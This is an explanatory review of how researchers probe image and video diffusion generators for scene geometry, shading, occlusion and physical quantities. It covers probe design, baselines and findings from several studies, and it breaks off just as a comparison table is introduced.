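# Probing image and video generators for scene geometry, physics and world models

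## How image and video generators work, and what an internal model of a scene would be

Image and video generators are neural networks that produce images or videos, usually from a written description. Their developers train them on very large collections of captioned images and clips. These collections typically have no labels for how far away things are, which way a surface faces or how a dropped object should fall. Yet many of the results look like photographs of solid, lit, three-dimensional places, so researchers have asked whether the networks compute something like depth or lighting while generating them. To find out, researchers examine the networks' internal numbers, alter them to see the effect, train the networks a little further to see what that brings out, and study the finished images and videos.

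### From noise to picture

Nearly all large image and video generators work on compressed pictures, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026). In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) explained that generating raw pixels wastes computation, because most of the bits in a digital image record detail that people cannot perceive. Their method uses two networks. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and to rebuild the image from it. A diffusion model then learns to generate latents.

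The VAE used in Peebles and Xie's *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) compresses a 256 by 256 colour image from 196,608 numbers to 4,096, arranged as a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers in each cell. Video VAEs also compress time. The one in *Wan* (2025), the technical report on an openly available family of video generators, shrinks a clip fourfold in time and eightfold in height and width, so 81 frames of 1280 by 720 pixels become 21 layers of 160 by 90 cells. It is trained to reconstruct its input faithfully, with extra loss terms that regularise the latents and keep textures sharp. No part of this training directly targets geometry or motion. Researchers who find depth information inside a generator therefore want to know whether the latent already contained it or the diffusion model computed it.

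The diffusion model learns by repairing damage. During training, a program takes a clean latent $Z_1$, draws a grid of pure random noise $Z_0$ of the same size, and mixes them:

$$Z_t = (1-t)\,Z_0 + t\,Z_1$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is all noise, and at $t=1$ it is the clean latent. The network receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the caption, and is trained with a squared-error loss to predict the difference $Z_1 - Z_0$, the direction from the noise to the clean latent. This method is called flow matching. *Self-Refining Video Sampling* (2026) notes that recent video generators commonly use it.

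Generation starts from random numbers and follows the directions that the network has learned to give:

$$\frac{dZ}{dt} = v(Z, t)$$

Here $Z$ is the latent in its current state, $t$ marks how far it has come from noise, and $v$ is the trained network. The network computes how any partly denoised latent should change next. The sampler takes a small step in that direction, runs the network again on the result, and repeats this tens or hundreds of times. The VAE's decoder then turns the final latent into pixels. The "velocity" $v$ is the rate of change of the whole latent, not the speed of an object in the video.

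A single large step from noise would produce a blurry picture, because a latent near noise could have come from many clean pictures and training on squared error pushes the network towards their average. The clean-sample estimate, $Z_t + (1-t)\,v(Z_t, t)$, is the finished latent that the network's output implies at time $t$. Near noise, it is a blur with a rough arrangement of light and dark. It sharpens as $t$ grows, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes as coarse-to-fine refinement. So if a generator settles the layout of a scene at any particular stage, it probably does so early.

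Older image generators such as Stable Diffusion predict the added noise instead of the velocity. Lai and colleagues treat the two as different ways to produce the same evolution from noise to data, and the difference is minor for probing. It matters more that papers number time in opposite directions. The *Wan* report puts clean video at $t=1$, while *Scaling Zero-Shot Reference-to-Video Generation* (2025) describes the same family of models with pure noise at $t=1$. It is therefore safer to describe latents as near noise, halfway or near clean than to give a value of $t$.

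The equation can also be solved backwards. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) start from the latent of a real video rather than a generated one and step towards noise, which gives the network's approximate internal state at every noise level.

The network $v$ usually has one of two designs, a U-Net or a diffusion transformer. A U-Net consists mainly of convolutions, operations that combine each cell with its neighbours. It shrinks the grid in stages and then enlarges it again, and some of its layers use self-attention, which lets distant cells exchange information directly. A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into small patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and passes the tokens through a stack of similar blocks built around self-attention. With patches of two by two cells, the 32 by 32 latent of Peebles and Xie becomes 256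 tokens, and their largest model has 28 blocks. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) observes that transformers have displaced U-Nets in the more advanced diffusion models. Many of the early studies of scene geometry, however, used the U-Net of Stable Diffusion. In both designs, the numbers that the inner layers compute are called activations. Each set of activations comes from a particular layer at a particular noise level, and a property may be easy to find in one set and missing from another.

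Captions can give a generator some spatial information during training. Wan's developers built caption data to cover camera angle, camera motion and relations such as left and right, though this is much coarser than a distance for every pixel. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) studied the first version of Stable Diffusion because its training included no explicit depth information, and avoided the next version because it incorporated depth.

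### What a scene contains

A photograph shows a white mug on a wooden table beside a window. A lemon sits half hidden behind the mug. Further along, a marble is rolling towards the table's edge.

The *depth* of a pixel is the distance from the camera to whatever the pixel shows, so it is smaller for the mug than for the lemon. Many methods recover only relative depth, which orders things from near to far without giving distances in metres. The *surface normal* is the direction the surface faces at that pixel. It points straight up everywhere on the tabletop and turns gradually from left to right around the side of the mug. A surface's normal follows from how its depth changes across the surface, but a small error in depth can cause a large error in the normal.

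*Albedo* is a surface's own colour, and *shading* is the light that falls on it. The image is approximately the product of the two, which makes them hard to separate. If the mug's glaze reflects 80 per cent of the light and its shaded side receives a quarter of the window's full light, the pixel has a brightness of 0.2. Dark wood that reflects 20 per cent in full light has the same brightness. A viewer needs the surroundings to tell a white object in shade from a dark one in sunshine. A *shadow* is a region where something blocks the light, such as the strip of table on the side of the mug away from the window. Its shape depends on the mug, the table and the position of the light.

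*Occlusion* occurs when one object hides another. The lemon continues behind the mug, although no pixel shows that part of it. *Support* occurs when one object holds another up. The table bears the mug's weight, and the mug would fall without it.

The marble's motion can only be seen in a video. Its *velocity* is its speed and direction in the room, which differs from the number of pixels it crosses per frame, because a distant marble crosses fewer pixels than a near one moving at the same speed. When the marble leaves the table, *gravity* adds about 9.8 metres per second to its downward speed every second, so it drops about 5 centimetres in the first tenth of a second, 20 in the first two tenths and 44 in the first three. Its forward speed hardly changes. A broader property, *physical plausibility*, is whether the events in a clip could happen. For example, a clip is implausible if the marble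 rolls behind the mug and never comes out the other side, even though nothing there could have stopped it.

### Why predicting pictures might reward representing a scene

The reason to expect such properties inside a generator is that one fact about the scene can determine many pixels. The position of the window determines the direction of every shadow, the bright edge of the mug and the glint on the marble. A network that computes that position once can fill in all of them consistently, which reduces its error. This should help most when the latent is close to noise, because it then shows almost no detail and the best available guess depends on the overall arrangement.

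Predicting video depends more directly on scene depth than generating a single image does. If a camera slides sideways, each stationary point shifts across the image by an amount inversely proportional to its depth, so a mug one metre away shifts four times as far as a wall four metres away. To predict the next frames accurately, a network needs depth or equivalent information.

But training doesn't require the network to learn the general rule. Esmati and colleagues point out that a model can produce a realistic video by generating motion statistically similar to the motion in its training set, without representing constant acceleration or conserved momentum. A network trained on footage of thousands of falling objects can blend the closest examples. The training error also doesn't weight mistakes by their physical importance. A shadow that points the wrong way may change only a small share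 of the latent's numbers, so it adds little to a squared error computed over all of them. Training collections may also include cartoons and special effects, and the objective rewards a good imitation of those just as it rewards a good imitation of a real fall.

Both arguments are plausible and compatible. A generator could represent depth, which is useful for nearly every photograph, but have only scattered remembered examples for collisions. We should therefore not expect the same answer for every property in the photograph of the mug.

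### Decodable, used, lawful

Suppose a researcher reports that a video generator "represents" the marble's speed. That can mean at least three things, each stronger than the last.

It can mean that the speed is *decodable*: a probe, which is a small model fitted to the generator's frozen activations, predicts the speed on clips that were not used to fit it. Decodability is a real property of the network, but it may be easy to achieve. Ordinary depth-estimation software recovers depth from a finished photograph, so a powerful enough probe can recover depth from any activations that preserve the photograph. Decodability is more informative when the probe is simple, such as a weighted sum, and when it outperforms the same kind of probe fitted to the model's input or to an untrained network's activations.

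It can mean that the generator *uses* the speed to produce the video. Chen and colleagues state that a high probe score does not imply any causal link between the activations and the output, since a layer can contain information that does not affect later layers. To test for a causal link, researchers can change the activations so that the probe's estimate of the marble's speed rises, let the generation continue, and check whether the marble in the video goes faster while the mug and the table stay much as they were.

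Or it can mean that the predictions are *lawful*, in that they follow the right rule in conditions that training did not cover. Ignoring air resistance, two marbles that roll off the same table take the same time to reach the floor, so one rolling twice as fast should land twice as far from the table. A generator that had learned this rule would get the distance right even for speeds above any in its training data. One that imitates the most similar training example would show the fast marble landing too close to the table. Evaluators have documented errors of this kind in generated video.

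Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the next. Esmati and colleagues report that plausibility can be decoded from generators whose own videos break the same physical laws. A failed probe does not refute the stronger claims either, since a network may encode speed in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. Lawful behaviour in one range of speeds is evidence about that range, and conditions further from it still need to be tested.

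### The dispute over "world model"

Public argument about video generators has mostly used the looser term "world model". The idea is usually traced to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds use small-scale models of reality to try out actions before taking them. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (February 2024) applied the idea to Sora, a diffusion transformer for video. OpenAI pointed to scenes that stay consistent as the camera moves and to people and objects that persist while hidden. It described these abilities as "purely phenomena of scale", with no built-in assumptions about three dimensions or objects, and concluded that further scaling was a promising path to simulators of the physical world. OpenAI also acknowledged that Sora got many basic interactions wrong, such as glass shattering, and that its objects persisted often but not always.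 It offered sample videos as evidence and did not examine the model's activations. OpenAI kept the aim of world simulation in *Sora 2 is here* (2025), but withdrew the Sora product in April 2026.

When the first Sora appeared, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that pixel-level prediction is "a terrible idea" for a world model meant for recognition or planning (quoted in The Decoder). He still held this view in his keynote at the 2026 European Conference on Computer Vision, where he urged researchers to give up generative models; 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* reproduces the talk in Chinese. His objection is that the next frame depends on facts that the current frame does not contain, such as whether somebody outside the shot is about to walk in. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), discards unpredictable detail and predicts only an abstract summary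 of the scene. The objection applies most strongly to a model that can give only one prediction for the next frame. A diffusion model avoids that form of the problem because it samples one of many possible continuations, but it still has to use capacity on unpredictable details such as ripples in a curtain.

In an interview, *对话智源王仲远* (董, 2026), Wang Zhongyuan, who heads the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, says that video generation is different from a world model, whose core task is to predict the next physical state. He asks for physical correctness, traceable effects of actions, consistency over long periods and broad generalisation. One of his tests is whether a clock that leaves the shot and returns has advanced by the time that passed. He also observes that a video generator will readily show a herd of flying pigs, and worries about a robot that runs on such a model. This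 example is weak evidence about what the generator represents, because an animator who knows that pigs fall can also draw them flying, but it is a valid warning about using the output for planning. Wang does not side with LeCun either, and argues that predicting visual summaries is no closer to predicting physical law.

Part of this dispute is over the definition of "world model", which the participants tend to define in favour of what they build. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), from a company that makes three-dimensional worlds, separates renderers, which output pixels, from simulators, which output the state of the world, and planners, which output actions. It classes video generators as renderers, which produce "what a viewer would see, not what is". In *From language models to world models*, the innovation laboratory of CNIL, the French data protection authority,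 excludes video generators for a different reason, that their videos are fixed and nobody can act inside them. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who complains that the phrase has come to stand for everything current AI lacks, and that researchers have not settled what such a model should contain.

Most of these definitions concern a system's output or purpose. Probing tests a narrower possibility, that the system has an *implicit world model*, meaning an internal representation of a scene's state and dynamics that it was never explicitly trained to form. In World Labs' terms, a renderer might contain part of a simulator. A scene's full state includes every object and its position, velocity and other properties, and experiments test for one part of it at a time.

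## How a property is read from a generator's activations

To test whether depth can be decoded from an image generator's activations, a researcher needs images with known depths and the activations the frozen generator computes for each. The researcher fits a probe to predict depth from the activations on some of the images and scores it on the rest.

In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023) describe a version of this procedure that works for many properties. They start with annotated photographs and turn each property into a yes-or-no question about two regions, such as whether one is farther away than the other. For each property, they fit probes on 400 images and use 100 more to choose the best layer and noise level. They then report the score on a separate test set of up to 1,000 images.

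Researchers use one set of images to choose the layer and sampling step, and another to score the chosen probe. Chen and colleagues, for example, probed 16 layers of Stable Diffusion at 15 sampling steps, which makes 240 probes for each property. If a researcher chose the best of those 240 by their scores on the test images and then reported that score, some of it would be luck.

Near-duplicates also have to stay on the same side of the split between fitting and testing data. Two frames of one video are almost the same picture, so a probe that memorised one during fitting could do well on the other in testing. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) therefore assign whole videos to either fitting or testing. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) keep all four clips of a scene together.

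### Where the activations come from

Let $h_\ell(Z,t)$ be the activations of layer $\ell$ when the network receives the latent $Z$ at time $t$, where $t=0$ is pure noise and $t=1$ is noise-free. Researchers obtain $Z$ by recording it while the generator samples, by adding noise to a real image or video, or by running the sampler backwards from a real video.

In recording, the most direct method, the researcher saves the intermediate activations $h_\ell(Z_t,t)$ that the network $v$ computes at every sampling step. These activations belong to states that the model actually reaches while generating a picture. But a generated picture has no measured depth, so the depth labels have to come from another model applied to the finished image. The researcher also has little control over the content and cannot, for example, specify that a marble rolls at exactly 0.1 metres per second.

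Real photographs can come with measured depths, but the network didn't generate them, so there are no activations from their generation to record. Feeding the clean photograph to the network is a poor substitute, because the network learned from noisy inputs. *Emergent Correspondence from Image Diffusion* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) instead adds noise to the photograph and runs the network once. For a flow-matching model, the input is the mixture $Z_t$ described earlier, with the latent of the real image as $Z_1$ and fresh random noise as $Z_0$. For older models such as Stable Diffusion, it is $\sqrt{\alpha}\,Z_1 + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,Z_0$, where $\alpha$ is close to 1 when the input is nearly clean and close to 0 when it is nearly all noise. Different draws of the noise give somewhat different activations, so the paper averages them over several draws.

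Researchers can add noise to a video made with a physics simulator, which provides exact labels. Kneifl and colleagues rendered 200 videos for each of three scenarios and took the speed, momentum or gravity in each video from the simulator. They gave the generators an empty prompt so that no caption could contradict the video. They also provided the clean first frame, which image-to-video models expect.

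Esmati and colleagues object that a deterministic sampler reaches each clean video from one particular noise sample along one particular path. Adding random noise to the video's latent generally gives a point off that path, especially at high noise levels. Kneifl and colleagues accept that their activations are "off-trajectory". If the sampler continued from such a point at a high noise level, it would probably produce a different video, to which the label does not apply. However, the network was trained on exactly this kind of mixture of latent and noise. The method is well suited to testing whether a network can extract a ball's speed from a heavily noised video, but it is less direct evidence about what the network computes when it generates a video of a moving ball itself.

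Esmati and colleagues instead run the sampler backwards from the real video. A sampling step uses the velocity at the noisier latent, so to undo it exactly they would need the velocity at the very latent they are trying to find. Solving for it takes repeated runs of the network at every step. They use the velocity at the latent they already have:

$$Z_{t-\Delta t} \approx Z_t - \Delta t\; v(Z_t, t)$$

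This method keeps the exact labels and gives states close to the model's own path, but it takes 100 network runs per video in the paper's main experiments. The paper proves a bound on the accumulated error that shrinks in proportion to the step size. However, the constant in that bound grows exponentially with how sharply the velocity responds to changes in the latent, so the bound alone does not guarantee that 100 steps are enough.

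The number of steps mattered a great deal. With 20 steps, sampling forwards again from the recovered noise reproduced the original video with only mild loss of quality, but the probe's accuracy at telling possible from impossible videos fell from 0.82 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. So a good reconstruction does not show that the intermediate states are correct. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the physical signal is found only in latents on the exact path. That seems too strong as a general rule, since Kneifl and colleagues decode physical quantities from latents that are not on such a path. Perhaps large backward steps produce latents unlike any in training, whereas adding noise does not.

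The two methods also differ in how much information about the video remains near noise. Added noise obscures the video. A latent recovered by reverse sampling looks like noise, but it still determines the whole video, because the sampler can regenerate the video from it. A high probe score near noise is therefore more surprising when the researcher added the noise.

### Pooling

A single layer produces far more numbers than a probe can use. When Kneifl and colleagues run an 81-frame clip through the larger Wan 2.1 model, each layer holds 32,760 tokens, and each token is a long list of numbers. With 200 labelled videos, a probe that gave every number its own weight would have vastly more weights than examples. Researchers therefore average, or *pool*, the activations first.

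Esmati and colleagues average over every token in the clip. This is simple and requires no knowledge of where anything is, but a small ball contributes very little to the average. Zhan and colleagues average within an annotated region $R$, after enlarging the grid of activations $F$ to the size of the image:

$$v_R = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{p \in R} F(p)$$

Kneifl and colleagues follow the object through the video and average only the tokens in a disk around it, about 1 to 2 per cent of the total. For gravity in Wan 2.1, a probe given the average around the ball explains 92 per cent of the variation, while the same kind of probe given the average of the whole clip explains 13 per cent.

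Pooling on an object requires the researcher to specify where the object is, so a disk that follows a moving ball might reveal the ball's direction through its own movement. Kneifl and colleagues tested this with a disk that mirrored the ball's movement on the other side of the frame. A probe recovered some information about direction from this disk, but substantially less than from the disk on the ball.

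A property that varies from pixel to pixel can be read without pooling. Chen and colleagues apply the same linear probe to each cell of a layer, which gives a coarse depth map, and then enlarge the map to the size of the image.

### How large the probe is

A linear probe predicts $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Kneifl and colleagues fit theirs by ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

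$$\sum_i \left(y_i - w \cdot h_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The last term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in a small data set. Researchers use linear classifiers in the same way for yes-or-no properties. Zhan and colleagues give their classifier the difference between the pooled activations of two regions, $v_A - v_B$, when the order of the regions matters, as it does for depth. They use the absolute difference for properties where order doesn't matter, such as whether the two regions are made of the same material.

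A multilayer perceptron, which is a small neural network, adds one or more hidden layers and can combine activations in nonlinear ways. Probes with attention are larger still. They read the tokens individually and can compare one frame with another. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a shallow transformer with four blocks. It receives the activations for four frames and outputs the three-dimensional position of each visible point, a depth map and the camera's pose.

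Larger probes usually score higher. Punzo and colleagues tested LTX-Video, a video generator, on pairs of similar clips, one physically possible and one not. A linear probe classified both clips correctly in 50 per cent of pairs, a small neural network in 69 per cent, and a probe with attention in 83 per cent. But a larger probe can compute part of the answer itself. A transformer probe that compares frames could learn to match points between them and triangulate their distances, even if the generator never computed a distance. Control tasks help to gauge how much a probe can learn on its own by measuring how well it fits arbitrary labels. When Huang and colleagues halved the width of their probe, every error rose, but the four models they compared stayed in the same order. With a probe of this size, the comparison between models is more informative than any single score.

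### Scores

| Score | What it measures | Value for an uninformative probe |
|---|---|---|
| R² | The share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain; 1 is perfect. | 0 for always guessing the mean; worse predictions are negative |
| AUC | The probability that a random positive example receives a higher score than a random negative one. | 0.5 |
| Dice | Twice the area shared by the predicted and true masks, divided by the sum of their areas; 1 is perfect. | Depends on the size of the masks |
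| RMSE | The square root of the average squared error, in the units of the labels; 0 is perfect. | The standard deviation of the labels, for always guessing the mean |
| Pairwise accuracy | How often the probe picks out the impossible clip when it receives a possible and an impossible version together. | 50% |

Zhan and colleagues prefer AUC to accuracy because it does not depend on the choice of threshold between yes and no. Huang and colleagues report AUC@30, a different measure that summarises how often the estimated camera pose is right as the permitted error grows from 0 to 30 degrees.

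Pairwise accuracy is more lenient than judging each clip alone, because the probe only has to rank two clips that share a setting. Punzo and colleagues use stricter scores. In one, the probe must classify both clips in a pair correctly, which happens a quarter of the time if each is guessed independently at random. In another, both possible clips of a scene must score higher than both impossible ones, which happens one time in six with a random ranking.

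### A small example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher fits a linear depth probe on many patches of many photographs, using only two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and obtains

$$\hat{d} = 1 + 2h_1 - h_2$$

The researcher then applies the linear probe to four patches of a new photograph. The last column shows the predictions of a second linear probe, fitted in the same way to the activations of a network with the same design but random weights.

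| Patch | True depth (m) | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Prediction, trained network (m) | Prediction, untrained network (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Chair | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Bookcase | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Wall | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

For the trained network, the errors are 0.2, −0.2, 0.3 and −0.3 metres. Their squares add up to 0.26, so the RMSE is $\sqrt{0.26/4} \approx 0.25$ metres. Always guessing the mean depth of 2.5 metres would give squared errors that add up to 5, so R² is $1 - 0.26/5 \approx 0.95$. For the untrained network, the RMSE is 1.07 metres and R² is 0.08, which is barely better than guessing the mean.

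The comparison suggests that training made depth easy to read, but it does not yet show that the diffusion model made it readable. If a linear probe on the latent reached an RMSE of 0.30 metres, most of the depth information would have been readable before the diffusion model ran.

### What the baselines rule out

Probing an *untrained network* shows whether the architecture and the probe are enough by themselves. Random layers still preserve colour and position, and the lower part of a photograph tends to show nearer objects, so a probe may recover a little depth from them. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the lowest RMSE on an untrained Stable Diffusion was 0.95, compared with an average of 0.47 on the trained one.

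The *noisy latent* is the network's input, so a probe on it measures how much was already readable. Kneifl and colleagues add the latent of the clean first frame, because their generators receive that too. The *clean latent* is a harder comparison, because it contains the whole video without noise. If a linear probe can read gravity from the activations but not from the clean latent, the network has at least made gravity easier to read, though it cannot have added facts about the clip that its input lacked.

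Latent baselines are at a disadvantage, though. A cell of Stable Diffusion's latent holds 4 numbers, while a cell in its middle layers holds 1,280, so the probe on the activations gets far more input. Averaging over time can also erase motion from the latent, whereas the network's attention layers combine information from different frames before the averaging. A chance-level score on an averaged latent is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The untrained network has the same width and attention layers as the trained one, so it controls for both problems, and a study with both baselines is more convincing than one with either alone.

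In a test with *shuffled labels*, the researcher reassigns the labels at random and repeats the whole procedure. A poor score then rules out a leak between the fitting and test data, or a probe so flexible that it scores well on anything. Kneifl and colleagues did this 50 times and got an average R² of −0.056. When Punzo and colleagues shuffled the labels within each pair, the score of their most powerful probe on LTX-Video fell from 84 per cent of pairs to 12 per cent.

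Shuffling does not show whether a probe has learned the intended property or something correlated with it. Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026), in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, probed a video generator on clips made by seven other generators and rated by people for physical common sense. The activations clustered strongly by which generator had made the clip. If some generators make more plausible videos than others, a probe could score well by recognising the source. The researchers therefore fitted new probes within each source. The AUC ranged from 0.53 to 0.71, so some signal remained, though very little for some sources.

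To check whether the probe itself computes the relations between frames, Huang and colleagues use a control in which DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, processes each frame separately. Anything the probe then recovers about how the frames fit together must come from the probe's own computation. Punzo and colleagues instead change the input, either by repeating a single frame for the length of the clip or by shuffling the frames. If the score stays about the same after shuffling, it cannot depend much on the order of events.

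### Labels that come from another model

Chen and colleagues took their depth labels from MiDaS, a network that estimates depth from a single image, and their foreground masks from another network, TRACER. MiDaS gives relative inverse depth, which is larger for nearer things and has no fixed unit, so their RMSE of 0.47 is not in metres. They also removed images unsuited to these labels, including corrupted images, flat artwork and images where TRACER found no foreground object. These removals and a screen for offensive content reduced the set from 1,000 generated images to 617. Their results therefore apply to the kinds of images the labelling models can handle.

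A probe fitted to labels from another model learns to reproduce that model's output, including its mistakes. If the depth estimator MiDaS assigns increasing depth to a road painted on a flat poster, a probe scores higher for repeating the mistake than for correctly predicting a flat surface. Random label errors lower every probe's score, but errors that the generator and the labelling model share can raise it.

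Huang and colleagues labelled real videos with VGGT, a network that estimates three-dimensional points, depth and camera poses from a set of frames. They ran it on every frame of a clip, although their probe receives only four, and judged the resulting labels much more accurate than the annotations supplied with the data sets. VGGT is built on DINO features, which could bias the labels towards what DINO-type models represent well. That bias would help the DINOv2 baseline, but DINOv2 still had the largest errors in locating points, so the bias does not explain why video generators did better. The absolute errors are less reliable because they measure distance from VGGT's estimates, not from the actual scene.

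## Depth, layout, shadows and occlusion in image generators

Much of the later work on scene geometry in image generators builds on a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues with the first version of Stable Diffusion. They fitted linear probes for relative depth and for whether each pixel belongs to the picture's main object or its background. The second property is a crude yes-or-no version of depth that suits the many Stable Diffusion images with a sharp subject in front of a blurred background. They used 246 of the 617 generated images to fit the probes and the other 371 to test them.

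At the last of the 15 sampling steps, the predicted masks of the main object had an average Dice score of 0.85 across the self-attention layers in the second half of the U-Net, where the grid grows again. The best score on an untrained network was 0.30. The average depth RMSE across the same layers was 0.47, about half the untrained network's lowest. The masks followed people's limbs and the legs of chairs, although each grid cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. The main objects included people, vehicles, furniture, animals and machinery, so the probes probably didn't score this well by detecting only one kind of object.

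### How early depth appears

The probe's performance improved steeply over the first five steps and changed little afterwards. By step 5 the Dice score was 0.84 and the depth RMSE 0.53. To a person, pictures decoded by the VAE this early are mostly noise. TRACER, the network that supplied the object masks, could not find the main object in these noisy pictures, while the probe outlined it at step 2. For an image of a hotel room, the probe recovered the layout by step 5, but MiDaS, which supplied the depth labels, failed on the decoded pictures until step 11.

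The comparison with TRACER and MiDaS is a little unfair, because they were built for ordinary photographs, not noisy images. Decoding the noisy latent also understates how much of the image has taken shape by then, because the generator's clean-sample estimate at the same step can be much easier to recognise. *CAST* (2026) decoded these estimates at every step for three newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, and used CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, to score each estimate's match to the prompt. The match improved quickly over roughly the first 10 to 20 per cent of denoising and then levelled off, and by that point the estimates showed the main layout.

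Step 2 of 15 is 13 per cent of the way through sampling, and step 5 is 33 per cent. The generators and samplers differ, so these fractions are only roughly comparable. But Chen and colleagues' result probably means that depth becomes readable at about the time the network's prediction of the final image first has a recognisable layout. The result is weak support for the idea that the network represents a scene's depth before it has any picture of it.

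Could the depth have come from the latent? To check, Chen and colleagues also probed the self-attention layer of the VAE:

| Sampling step | Network | Main object (Dice, higher is better) | Depth (RMSE, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Diffusion model | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 5 | VAE | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| 15 | Diffusion model | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| 15 | VAE | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The VAE learned to decode clean latents, so its failure at step 5 is unsurprising, and step 15 is the fairer comparison. At step 15, a linear probe on the VAE found the main object fairly well but predicted depth badly. The diffusion model therefore appears to make depth much easier to read than it was in the latent. Chen and colleagues also edited the diffusion model's activations to test whether it uses them to generate the image.

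### Seven questions about pairs of regions

A depth map covers only part of what a scene contains. Zhan and colleagues used their yes-or-no questions about pairs of regions to test seven properties, and compared Stable Diffusion with DINOv2, its predecessor DINOv1, OpenCLIP (a version of CLIP) and VQGAN (an older image generator). The table gives each model's AUC on the test photographs as a percentage, where 50 is chance.

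| Question about regions A and B | Photographs | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP | DINOv1 | VQGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are they on the same plane? | ScanNetv2 | 96.3 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 91.4 | 81.3 |
| Are they on perpendicular planes? | ScanNetv2 | 86.0 | 82.1 | 71.8 | 71.3 | 62.0 |
| Are they made of the same material? | DMS | 83.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 65.5 |
| Does B support A? | NYUv2 | 92.1 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 90.8 | 84.1 |
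| Is one the shadow of the other? | SOBA | 95.4 | 95.8 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 89.0 |
| Are they parts of one object that something else divides? | Separated COCO | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.2 | 79.9 | 78.4 |
| Is A farther away than B? | NYUv2 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 97.1 | 91.8 |

Stable Diffusion scores high on every question, but some of the questions are easier than they seem. For depth, Zhan and colleagues kept only pairs in which one region is at least 1.2 times as far away as the other, because people also struggle to judge smaller differences. Even the weakest model gets above 90 on these pairs. An object usually touches its own shadow or lies near it, so a classifier might answer many of the shadow questions correctly from how close the regions are. For the shared-plane question, the positive pairs are pieces of one surface, such as two patches of the same floor, and often have the same colour and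 texture.

The question about perpendicular planes has fewer shortcuts, because two surfaces, such as a tabletop and a wall, can look alike or different and be near or far apart whether or not they are perpendicular. Scores also vary most across models on this question, from 62 to 86, and Stable Diffusion has its largest lead over DINOv2. This result is probably the best evidence in the table that the activations encode surface orientation.

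Results were weaker for occlusion and material, partly because of how the test was designed. For occlusion, the classifier has to decide whether two visible pieces, such as the two ends of a sofa with something in front of its middle, belong to one object, not whether the sofa continues behind the obstacle. It receives only the absolute difference between the two regions' averaged activations, so it should do best when parts of one object have similar activations and parts of different objects do not. The ends of a sofa fit that pattern, but a person's face and shoes don't, and neither do two people in the same uniform. The material test has a similar problem. In one photograph, two framed pictures count as the same material because glass covers both, whatever the pictures show.

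The occlusion classifier scored only 86.7 on the pairs used to fit it, compared with 83.8 on the validation images. More photographs alone would not help much, because a linear rule on these differences doesn't fit even the training pairs well. The material classifier's score dropped further, from 87.6 on its training pairs to 81.5 on the validation images, so it might improve with more data. DINOv2 scored within half a point of Stable Diffusion on both properties, which suggests that the difficulty is not specific to generators. Zhan and colleagues note that even the best segmentation models struggle to group the separated parts of an object.

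Stable Diffusion's pictures show some of the same weaknesses. When filling in a masked part of a photograph, it gave a cat a new tail and left the visible piece of tail unattached, and in another picture it blurred the boundary between two materials. In other cases it joined the separated parts correctly. These are a few selected examples, so they illustrate the probe results but add little evidence.

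The same layer worked best for all seven properties, in the second of the four stages that enlarge the U-Net's grid. The best noise level, on a scale from 0 for a clean latent to 1,000 for pure noise, was 20 for material, 60 for depth, 120 for support, 160 for shadows and perpendicular planes, 180 for occlusion and 360 for a shared plane. Material presumably depends on fine texture, which a little noise hides, while the broad extent of a floor remains visible under much more noise.

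All of these levels are closer to a clean image than to pure noise, but depth appeared early in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The findings need not conflict, because Zhan and colleagues used noised photographs and an empty prompt, so heavy noise removed most of the information about the scene available to the network. Chen and colleagues recorded the network while it generated an image from a prompt.

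### One view and several views

In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) tested whether the features of frozen models could be used to predict depth and surface normals at every pixel, in images of rooms and of single objects. This requires much more than deciding which of two regions is farther away. They also tested whether the features of a point stay similar when the camera moves. The generator they tested was the standard text-to-image Stable Diffusion 2.1. They gave it an empty prompt and latents with little added noise, which worked best.

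For depth and normals, they used a convolutional probe that reads several layers together. They argued that linear probes suit categories, which good features should separate linearly, but that a model has no obvious reason to store depth linearly or in a single layer. As with other large probes, the differences between models are more informative than the individual scores.

They tested matching without a probe. For each point in one image, they searched the other image for the point with the most similar features. The table shows three of the models. For each model and data set, the matching scores come from the single layer with the best overall results.

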